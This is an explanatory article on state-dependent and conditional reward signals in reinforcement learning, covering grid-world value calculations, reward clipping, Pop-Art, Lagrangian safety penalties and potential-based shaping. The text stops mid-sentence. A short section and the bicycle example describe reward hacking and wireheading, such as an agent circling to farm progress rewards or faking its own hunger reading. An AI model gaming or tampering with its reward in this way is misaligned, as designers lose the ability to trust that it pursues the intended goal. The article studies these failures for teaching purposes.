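# Conditional and context-dependent reward signals in reinforcement learning agents

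## How a reward can depend on state and context

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to train agents that play games and control robots, and more recently to train language models.

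The simplest rewards are fixed, such as one point for every win. But the reward for an event can depend on circumstances. A simulated animal can get more reward for food when it is hungry, and a language model can be rewarded for a joke in a chat but penalized for it in a legal summary. Designers make rewards conditional to speed up learning, to model needs and moods, or to stop an agent from accumulating one quantity without limit. The effect of such a reward on an agent depends on a few basic facts about rewards, which a small grid can illustrate.

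### A robot on a grid

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) uses a grid of three rows and four columns. A robot starts in the top left corner. The second square of the middle row is a wall. The last square of the middle row is an exit with a reward of −1, and the square below it is an exit with a reward of +1. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and veers to each side with probability 0.1. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Every move has a reward of −0.04.

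The *state* is everything the reward and the next step depend on, which here is just the square the robot stands in. The *action* is the move it tries. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step: −0.04 for a move, plus 1 or minus 1 if the move ends at an exit. An *episode* is one run from start to exit.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A fixed list of moves would not be enough. "Down, down, right, right, right" leads to the +1 exit, but the probability that all five moves work as intended is only 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Otherwise, the robot strays into squares that the list doesn't cover.

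The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts for about 39% of its full amount. Gao suggests that this γ can be read as a 10% chance, at each step, of not reaching the next one. In the grid, γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

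The *value* of a state is the return the agent expects from there onward. Under the best policy, the start square has a value of 0.705, and the square just left of the +1 exit has 0.918. The top right corner has only 0.388, because a robot that tries to leave it can easily slip into the −1 exit. The best action in a square is the one with the highest average value over the squares it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In the third square of the top row, these averages are 0.6511 for left, 0.6323 for down, 0.5931 for up and 0.4375 for right, leaving out the 0.04 deducted for every move. Left is slightly better than down because down, though the shorter way to the +1 exit, goes past the −1 exit.

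An agent that is still learning has only estimates of these values, and it corrects them by the *temporal difference error*. This is the gap between what the agent expected and the reward plus the discounted value of the state it then reached:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the robot tries to go down from the start square. If it succeeds, it reaches a square worth 0.762, and δ = −0.04 + 0.762 − 0.705 = 0.017, slightly better than expected. If it bumps into the side wall, δ is −0.04. If it veers right, to a square worth 0.655, δ is −0.09. The average of the three errors, weighted by their probabilities, is zero up to rounding, as it should be when the agent's estimates are right. If the average isn't zero, the estimate for that square is off and the agent adjusts it.

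### Which changes to a reward matter

Multiplying every reward in the grid by ten makes every return, and therefore every value, ten times as large. Left then scores 6.511 and down 6.323, so left is still the better choice. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the general result that scaling by a positive constant never changes which policies are best, whatever the transition probabilities. A worked problem in Stanford University's *CS234* (2022), a reinforcement learning course, applies this result. If every reward is between 0 and some maximum, multiplying all of them by (1 − γ) and dividing by that maximum keeps every value between 0 and 1 without changing which policy is best. A neural network may not find that policy as easily after scaling, however, because the temporal difference errors grow or shrink along with the rewards.

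Changing the ratios between rewards is another matter. A cost of 0.4 per move with exits worth ±10 gives the same policy as before. A cost of 0.4 with exits still worth ±1 does not. Gao works through five cases in which the exits stay fixed and only the reward per move changes (they are illustrations, with gaps between the ranges):

| Reward per move | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Mostly heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
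| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the other |
| −0.04 | Goes the long way round, by the left column and the bottom row, even from the top right corner |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all: beside the −1 exit it pushes into the inner wall until it slips clear |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits and never leaves |

The table also shows what happens when a designer adds a constant to the reward for every step. Adding 0.05 changes the reward for each move from −0.04 to +0.01, and the robot then paces the grid for ever instead of seeking the exit. This happens because an episode of n moves gains n times the constant, so long episodes gain more than short ones. The shift would not change the robot's behaviour if all episodes had the same length, or if the task never ended and γ were below 1, in which case a constant c would add the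 same c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state.

The best policy also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an endless walk at +0.01 a move is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so the robot would do better to leave by the +1 exit. Potential-based shaping, an extra reward for progress covered in a later section, is another change that does not alter the best policy.

Doubling all rewards in every state does not change the best policy, but doubling them only while the agent is hungry can, because it changes the ratio between a reward now and a reward after a meal. This effect is easy to miss because, at any one moment, the rule looks like plain scaling.

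### Three ways for a reward to vary

Suppose a robot stands one square to the left of the top right corner of the grid, where food is available for one move only. Reaching the food gives a reward of 1 if the robot is hungry and 0 if it is full, and hunger affects nothing else. For a full robot, the food doesn't change the action values, so moving left is still worth 0.6511 and moving right 0.4375. For a hungry robot, the food adds 0.8 × 1 to the value of moving right, because the move succeeds eight times in ten, and this raises the value to 1.2375. The best action changes from left to right, but the reward function stays the same because hunger is part of the state. This is a *state-dependent reward*, a fixed rule whose output for the same event differs with the state.

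Often the task contains no such fact, and the designer has to add one. In a grid where the state is only the robot's square, the designer might add a hunger counter that goes up with every move and down with every meal. The state is then a pair, square and hunger. With six levels of hunger, the nine squares in which the robot has to choose become 54 states, and the policy needs an action for each. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses agents of this type. Their reward depends on how far they bring their internal condition back towards a set point, its ideal level, and their network receives readings of both that condition and the outside world. (Rewards of this kind are based on drives, which have their own section.) Once the counter is in the state, the mathematics is the same as for any state-dependent reward. In practice, though, the agent also has to learn how its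 own actions change the counter, since eating now lowers the reward for the next meal.

A *revised reward* differs in that a person or procedure changes the rule or its weights during training. Suppose the designer cuts the reward for food from 1 to 0.1 halfway through training. For the hungry robot, the value of moving right drops from 1.2375 to 0.5175 and left becomes the best action, even though the robot's square and hunger are the same as before.

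The output of a reward rule with parameters θ and input x can vary because an update changes θ, or because x changes while θ stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) counts only the first case as dynamic. The paper makes this distinction for extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning, but it also applies to rewards in general. People confuse the two cases because a plot of reward over time rises and falls in both. A simple check is to give the rule the same state, action and next state at the start and end of training. If the outputs match for every such input, the rule is fixed.

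If the reward rule is fixed, experience from early in training remains valid evidence about later rewards. If the rule is revised, the agent has to unlearn value estimates based on the old rule, and there may be no single policy that was best throughout training.

### When the agent cannot sense what the reward depends on

A fixed rule keeps the problem well defined because of the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state or reward. A hunger-dependent reward has this property as long as hunger is part of the state. But the agent may not observe the full state. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that noise or missing information can make the agent's observations non-Markovian even when the underlying process is Markovian.

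Suppose the same robot is next to the same food and its reward still depends on hunger, but it can no longer sense whether it is hungry. If it is hungry on one visit in ten, at random, going right is worth 0.4375 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.5175 on average, which is less than the 0.6511 for going left. The robot therefore learns to go left every time, even when it is hungry and going right is worth nearly twice as much. If it is hungry on half of its visits, going right averages 0.8375, so the robot learns to go right every time, and when it is full it makes a pointless trip to the most dangerous corner of the grid. In both cases, it has learned the best policy available to an agent that cannot tell whether it is hungry.

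More training would not help. In the half-and-half case, the reward for food is 1 or 0 even though the robot's observations are the same, so its best estimate is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 each time. The reward rule is fixed, but the robot lacks one of the rule's inputs, so the reward seems random, or seems to change during training, to anyone who looks only at the robot's observations.

An agent that cannot sense the state its reward depends on can sometimes use memory instead. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent in a corridor that can enter a certain room, and collect a reward there, only if it has already visited the room with the key. The same move from the same corridor therefore earns a reward only some of the time. Pairing each observation with a memory state that records the earlier visit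 removes the ambiguity. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) points out that past rewards can carry information about a hidden state, so they are worth remembering too. If a robot has just earned a reward of 1 for food, that reward shows that it was hungry a moment ago and has now eaten. If hunger builds up steadily after a meal, counting moves since the last meal is nearly as good as sensing hunger directly.

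The general form of this idea is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classical result that an agent can do as well with a policy based only on the belief state as with one based on its whole history. It can still do much worse than an agent that senses the hidden state directly. If the robot's hunger is purely random and it gets no clue before it moves, its belief stays at one in ten and it goes left as before.

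Agents can also differ in how accurately they sense their needs. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built a six-by-six grid with food and water in which an agent had to survive for 60 steps. It read its internal condition through four noisy channels, one of them a dummy, and had a fixed budget of accuracy to divide among them. With an even split, each channel was right 65% of the time, and the agent survived 19.9% of its episodes. A second agent gave 90% accuracy to whichever need it believed most urgent and about 57% to each of the others. It survived 41.4% of its episodes, compared with about 66% for a planner that knew the true workings of the environment. Giving the extra accuracy to the least urgent need did worse than the even split. These agents did not learn from a reward. They used active inference,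 a method in which the agent picks actions to bring its observations close to preferred ones. The result therefore bears on how much it matters to sense needs accurately, and applies to hunger-dependent rewards only by analogy.

### Hacking, wireheading and "emotion-like" signals

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. The robot that paces the grid for +0.01 a move is a small example, if the designer wanted it to find the exit. *Wireheading* means earning reward by tampering with the reward channel or its inputs. A hunger-dependent reward is vulnerable in a way that a fixed reward for food is not, because an agent that could set its own hunger reading to "hungry" would get the full reward for every meal.

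Researchers often describe conditional rewards in terms of feelings such as hunger, mood, curiosity or guilt. "Emotion-like" here means that a signal plays a role emotions are thought to play, such as making one need more pressing than another. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything.

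## Large fixed rewards and penalties, and adjustable alternatives

The simplest way to make an agent avoid something is to attach a large penalty to it. Designers often choose the size of the penalty by intuition. The best policy is the same over a wide range of penalties, but a penalty below that range can make the agent reckless, and one above it can stop the agent from acting at all.

### What a fall should cost

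Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the discount factor is 0.95. A short path takes four steps, but on arrival the robot has a 5% chance of a fall, which ends the episode with a penalty P in place of the goal reward. A safe path takes ten steps. The robot can also stay put, which pays 0. Discounting multiplies a reward on the fourth step by 0.95³ and one on the tenth step by 0.95⁹:

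Short path: 0.95³ × (0.95 − 0.05P)

Safe path: 0.95⁹ = 0.630

With no penalty, the short path is worth 0.815 and is the better choice. The two paths are equal in value when the penalty P is about 4.3. Above that, the robot should take the safe path, so penalties of 10 and 1,000 lead to the same behaviour.

Few safe paths are perfectly safe, however. If this one carries a 0.1% chance of a fall, its value becomes 0.95⁹ × (0.999 − 0.001P), and the choice looks like this:

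| Penalty for a fall | Short path | Safe path, no falls | Safe path, 0.1% falls | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.772 | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.630 | 0.623 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −42.1 | 0.630 | −0.0006 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1,000, staying put is now slightly better than any other policy. This is correct if the damage from a fall really is a thousand times the value of the goal. But a designer who chose 1,000 only to mean "avoid this" gets a robot that never leaves its starting point. A large bonus has the opposite effect. A goal worth 1,000 with a penalty of 10 is the same problem as a goal worth 1 with a penalty of 0.01, so the robot takes the short path.

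The large penalty also makes learning harder. On the safe path with a 0.1% risk, the standard deviation of the return is 0.22 when the penalty for a fall is 10 and 19.9 when it is 1,000. The larger penalty makes the variance about 8,300 times as large. To estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1, the agent needs about 5 trips with the smaller penalty and about 40,000 with the larger one.

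A single fall can greatly distort an agent's estimates. For example, an agent might move its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result and, after a long run without falls, value the last step of the safe path at 1. A penalty of 10 for falling would lower this estimate to −0.1, and one successful trip would make it positive again. A penalty of 1,000 would lower it to about −99. The agent would then need 44 successful trips before the step looked better than staying put, and it would seldom make those trips because staying put would have the higher estimate.

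### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Early work on Atari video games reduced large rewards. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives top scores that range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Because scores vary this much, a learning rate that works in one game can fail in another.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained a neural network on seven games, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training only. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published a fuller version of this agent, called DQN (deep Q-network). According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), they clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, which let them use the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for every game.

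Clipping changes the ratios between rewards, so it can do harm, unlike the scaling in the previous section. In the fall example, it turns a penalty of 10 or 1,000 into a penalty of 1, and the robot goes back to the short path. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but an agent with clipped rewards gets 1, the same as for a pellet. The agent therefore learns to maximize how often it gets a reward rather than its total score. The 2013 paper acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance.

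### Pop-Art

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed to leave the rewards alone and rescale what the network has to predict. Their method, Pop-Art, works on the *target*, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The network outputs a normalized value, and the agent multiplies it by a scale σ and adds a shift μ to get the actual value.

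Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 0.4 for some action, so the action's value is 5 × 0.4 + 10 = 12. The next target is 110.

1. Pop-Art updates its running statistics. The mean of the targets moves a fraction β towards the new target, and the mean of their squares does the same. With β = 0.1, μ rises from 10 to 20 and σ from 5 to 30.4.
2. It adjusts the network's last layer to cancel the change. It multiplies the weights by σ/σ_new and sets the bias b to (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new. The normalized output goes from 0.4 to −0.263, and the action's value is still 30.4 × (−0.263) + 20 = 12.
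3. The network learns from the normalized error. The target is now (110 − 20)/30.4 = 2.96, so the error is about 3.2, where the raw error would have been 98.

Without the second step, the action's value would jump from 12 to about 32 just because the scale had changed, and the values of other actions would shift too. The first step also caps the normalized target at √((1 − β)/β), which is 3 here, however large the raw target is.

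This matters most for rare, extreme outcomes such as the fall. In a test outside reinforcement learning, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to output numbers up to 1,023, but showed it 65,535 once every thousand samples. With plain training, the updates had to be so small to keep the outliers from disrupting the network that it barely learned in between. Rescaling without the second step led to faster learning but large errors after each outlier. Full Pop-Art did much better than both.

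On 57 Atari games, they compared Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, with clipping and with Pop-Art on unclipped rewards. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points of the human-normalized score, and the mean difference was 34 points. Individual games changed far more:

| Game | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|
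| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent instead shot at anything that moved, and it scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute its higher score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to considering about the next dozen seconds. With that short horizon, training on the clipped reward happened to work better than training on the true one.

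Later results are mixed in the same way. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of human performance on clipped rewards and 101% on unclipped ones, so clipping still helped a little. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent scored barely 60% on clipped rewards and close to 0% on unclipped ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping helps because collecting many rewards, regardless of size, fits the way many Atari games are designed. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a method that squashes large values with a fixed function had overtaken Pop-Art on unclipped rewards.

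Pop-Art can also fail when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by 1,000. A standard agent's score fell from 0.993 to 0.002, while the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When the rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, both agents scored close to zero. Clipping is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports the raw game scores.

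### A penalty that adjusts itself

Pop-Art makes a large penalty easier to learn from, but the designer still has to decide what a fall should cost. The usual alternative is to set a limit on how often falls may happen and let training find the penalty. The agent then maximizes

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost per episode (here, the chance of a fall) and d the limit. The number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm changes it by

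λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is the multiplier's own learning rate. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it.

If the safe path in the robot example has a 0.1% risk, the robot switches paths at a penalty of about 4.38. The limit is 1%, η = 10, and λ starts at 4.2. The robot finds the best path for each new λ before the next update.

- At 4.2 the robot takes the short path and falls 5% of the time, so λ becomes 4.2 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4.6.
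- At 4.6 it takes the safe path and falls 0.1% of the time, so λ becomes 4.6 + 10 × (0.001 − 0.01) = 4.51.
- At 4.51 it stays on the safe path, and λ becomes 4.42.

After one more update, λ is 4.33 and the robot returns to the short path. From then on it switches between paths, taking the short one in about 18% of rounds. The fall rate averages 1% across rounds, as the designer asked, but in any given round the robot's policy has a fall rate either far below that limit or five times it.

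Changing λ revises the reward, so value estimates that include the penalty go out of date. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, avoided this by having the agent learn the values of rewards and costs separately, so that a new λ changes only how the agent combines them. They also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ otherwise produces updates big enough to destabilize learning.

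### Oscillation and how to damp it

The swings can be much worse with a neural network, because the policy takes time to respond. Stooke and colleagues trace the problem to the update rule, which adds up past violations. As long as the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already dropping fast. λ is therefore at its peak when the cost reaches the limit, which makes the agent needlessly cautious. Then λ falls until the agent breaks the limit again.

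Control engineers know this pattern from *integral control*, in which a controller reacts only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, J_C − d, and I is the running sum of violations, which cannot go below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are weights that the designer sets. The Δ term reacts at once and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The ∂ term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

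The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons and incur a cost when they touch a hazard. With the ordinary update, cost overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Raising the multiplier's learning rate removed these swings but lowered the return, because the multiplier then jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of learning rates.

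Multipliers are also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If all rewards become ten times as large, λ must also become ten times as large to have the same effect, and it takes longer to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. On one task, learning was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

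Researchers are still working on the update rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimator that tracks disturbances during training and compensates for them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is always at one of two extremes, depending on whether the cost is above or below the limit. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes λ respond smoothly to the size of the violation.

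### Multipliers that differ by state

A single multiplier limits the total amount of unsafe behaviour in an episode, so the agent can be reckless in one place if it is cautious everywhere else. Enforcing a limit in every state requires a multiplier that depends on the state, λ(s). *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) describes an early version by Ma and colleagues from 2021, in which a second neural network computes the multiplier from the state.

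*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies these multipliers to autonomous driving. In that paper's theory, a multiplier of zero means the state is safe, a finite nonzero one means it is on the boundary, and an infinite one means the car can no longer meet the limit. In practice, the multipliers need a cap, so *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets a large maximum to keep λ(s) from growing indefinitely in states where no policy would be safe.

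Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Because a neural network generalizes, raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. And when the agent stops visiting a hazard, the network can lose the high penalty it learned there. Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted. It also calculates a target multiplier for each state, max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0), and trains the network to match it. Here λ(s) is the current multiplier, F(s) is the predicted future cost from the state, and ρ is the penalty strength, which rises during training up to a cap. If λ(s) is 2, ρ is 1 and F(s) is 0.5, the target is 2.5.

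Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs per task. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the highest normalized return and low costs, and its training curves were much steadier than those of an ordinary multiplier network. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since the penalty around an obstacle rose with the robot's speed, and a faster robot needs more room to brake.

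A multiplier that depends on state and action is not always necessary. The theory in *EigenSafe* (2025) requires one, but a single multiplier for all states and actions grew large enough during training to enforce the safety constraint.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties compared

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of fixed and adjustable multipliers in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and picked the best one for each cost limit. Then they compared it with a multiplier adjusted by the ordinary update and one adjusted by PID control, with ten runs each. The results for the four navigation tasks are shown below as average return, with average cost in brackets. Bold marks the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

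| Task and cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | **43.4 (3.9)** | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | **6.6 (9.1)** | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | **0.5 (7.8)** | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | **0.6 (8.9)** | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | **46.1 (23.4)** |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
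| Button, 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | **5.4 (24.9)** |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | **5.5 (20.4)** |

At the strict limit, the ordinary update kept the average cost within bounds on all four tasks, while PID did so on only one. At the looser limit, PID succeeded on three tasks and the ordinary update on one, though the ordinary update exceeded the limit only slightly on the other three. An adaptive method did best in six of the seven cases where any method met the limit, but the best adaptive method varied with the limit, and many of the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs. The fixed multiplier was competitive, but only after a search over 25 values.

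*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often agents broke the limit when a fixed or an adaptive multiplier was applied to the same trained network. The adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by 1.0 percentage point in DarkRoom, 2.2 in HalfCheetah and 2.3 in CarGoal, where it also lowered the return. These gains are modest, and some may have little to do with adaptation. In HalfCheetah and CarGoal, the adaptive multiplier peaked above the fixed one, so the agent may have responded to the bigger penalty. The difference was smallest in DarkRoom, where the two multipliers were similar in size.

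*OSIL* (2026), which learns safe behaviour from recorded examples, provides more support for adaptation. On the Point-Circle2 task, its adaptive coefficient consistently led to lower costs than a fixed one across five settings from 0.0001 to 0.1, although the results varied with the setting.

### The case for a fixed penalty

With an adaptive penalty, the designer no longer has to decide how large the penalty for a fall should be, but does have to choose a limit, a starting value and a learning rate, and for PID control, three weights. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a starting value or learning rate that is too high can leave the agent with a low reward, and that one that is too low can lead it to break the limit.

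A limit set too low can also make the falling robot stay put, as a penalty of 1,000 did. If the designer sets the limit at 0.05%, half the risk of the safe path, λ rises to 999, and the robot then stops moving. With η = 10, this takes roughly 200,000 updates, during which the robot seems to work normally.

A fixed penalty is a single number that anyone can read and check, and it stays the same during training. It is also the natural choice when the designer knows the size of the damage in the same units as the reward, such as money, because the agent then weighs the risk as the designer would.

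Even without that knowledge, a rough guess at the penalty may be enough. In the fall example, any penalty from about 4.4 to 999 puts the robot on the safe path. With a penalty of 5, it falls in 0.1% of episodes, a tenth of the 1% limit. A perfectly tuned mixture of the two paths would reach the 1% limit and earn only about 5% more reward from reaching the goal.

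## Extra rewards for progress, and when they leave the goal unchanged

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal may rarely reach it by chance, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the extra rewards and never finish the task. A theorem from 1999 gives a form of extra reward that avoids this.

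### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. The agent had to learn both skills at once, so it was unlikely to reach the target by luck. Bahrpeyma recounts that a reward for progress, meant to help, led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly instead of going to the target.

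Riding in a circle brings the bicycle closer to the target for half of each lap and takes it further away for the other half. The agent gains reward overall if the rewards for approaching exceed the deductions for retreating. Suppose it gets 0.01 points for every metre it moves closer and loses nothing when it moves away. Riding straight to a target 1,000 metres away earns 10 points and ends the episode. A circle 50 metres across earns 0.5 points per lap, so after 20 laps the circling agent also has 10 points, and it can keep circling until the episode ends. Without discounting, enough laps will outweigh any bonus for reaching the target.

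The obvious repair is to deduct 0.01 for every metre lost. A full lap then earns nothing, because the total depends only on how far the bicycle is from the target at the beginning and at the end. (A later section describes agents that farmed a satiation reward by resetting it.)

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general rule in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. A move from s to s′ then earns the task reward plus

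F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, the potential could be 0.01 for each metre gained since the start. As Bahrpeyma states the theorem, adding F to the rewards of a discounted task leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

The proof only requires adding up the extra rewards over an episode, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T moves, all that remains is

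γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any starting state, so the value of every action in a state s drops by Φ(s), and the best action doesn't change.

A loop from A to B and back to A earns

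γΦ(B) − Φ(A) + γ[γΦ(A) − Φ(B)] = −(1 − γ²)Φ(A)

The potential of B cancels. If Φ(A) is zero, the agent gains nothing from the loop, and if Φ(A) is positive, the agent loses reward. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(A) = 5, it loses about 0.1 per lap.

Bahrpeyma points out that single moves within a loop can still earn a positive extra reward. When the potential is negative, the whole loop earns one too. For example, if Φ(A) is −5, the agent gains about 0.1 on its first lap from A, and if it circles forever, its discounted gains add up to 5. But every other policy that starts from A also gains 5 from shaping, so circling has no advantage.

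The factor γ in F is easy to leave out, but doing so can change the best policy. Suppose the bicycle is in a state with potential 9.9, one step from the target, and arriving earns a task reward of 1. The potential at the target is 0, for reasons explained below. If F is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), arriving gives a total reward of 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, while circling the target at the same distance gives 0, so the best policy is never to arrive. If F is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99, arriving still gives −8.9, but circling gives −0.099 per step, a discounted total of −9.9 if it continues forever. Arriving is then better by 1, the task reward.

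Conversely, if an extra reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, it must have this form, apart from a rescaling of the rewards, to be safe for all transition probabilities and task rewards. In an endless task, the constant reward c per step from the first section is the shaping reward for a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which is why it did no harm there. Rewards for reducing a drive such as hunger, covered in the next section, are similar to shaping rewards because they also depend on the change in a number assigned to the state.

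### States that end the episode

When an episode ends after T moves, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and it may depend on what the agent did. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the episode. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ showed in 2017 that an agent can learn a different solution if the designer doesn't do this.

Suppose the designer of the bicycle task sets the potential to zero at the target but forgets that a fall also ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent that reaches the target gains 9.9 points of shaping on the way, loses them on the last step and keeps the task reward of 1. An agent that falls over just short of the target keeps its 9.9 points and, after a penalty of 1 for falling, ends up with 8.9. The best policy is therefore to ride almost to the target and then fall over. If the potential after a fall is also zero, an episode that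 ends in a fall earns −1 in total, and the agent no longer has an incentive to fall.

The same rule explains why adding a constant to the reward for each move kept the grid robot from ever leaving, because the potential must be zero at the exits and a nonzero constant potential cannot meet that requirement.

### Why shaping can speed up learning

Shaping helps, even though it adds the same amount to the return of every policy, because the agent gets information about a state as soon as it arrives there. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora for agents that keep a table of action values. An agent with shaping whose table starts at zero makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose table starts at Φ(s) for each state, so the potential serves as a first guess at the values. The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state.

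If the guess Φ(s) equals the true value V(s), an agent can choose correctly by looking only at its next reward. The shaped reward is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal difference error from the first section. In the third square of the grid's top row, for example, moving left has an average shaped reward of zero, and moving right has −0.21.

In practice, potentials are rough guesses, and the theorem does not imply that they help. Bahrpeyma reports that Gupta and colleagues found settings in 2023 in which potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse. A misleading potential does not change the best policy, but it can send the agent to the wrong places for much of its training.

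### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example to phase out guidance that the agent no longer needs. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to do this without losing the guarantee. Each move has to use the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

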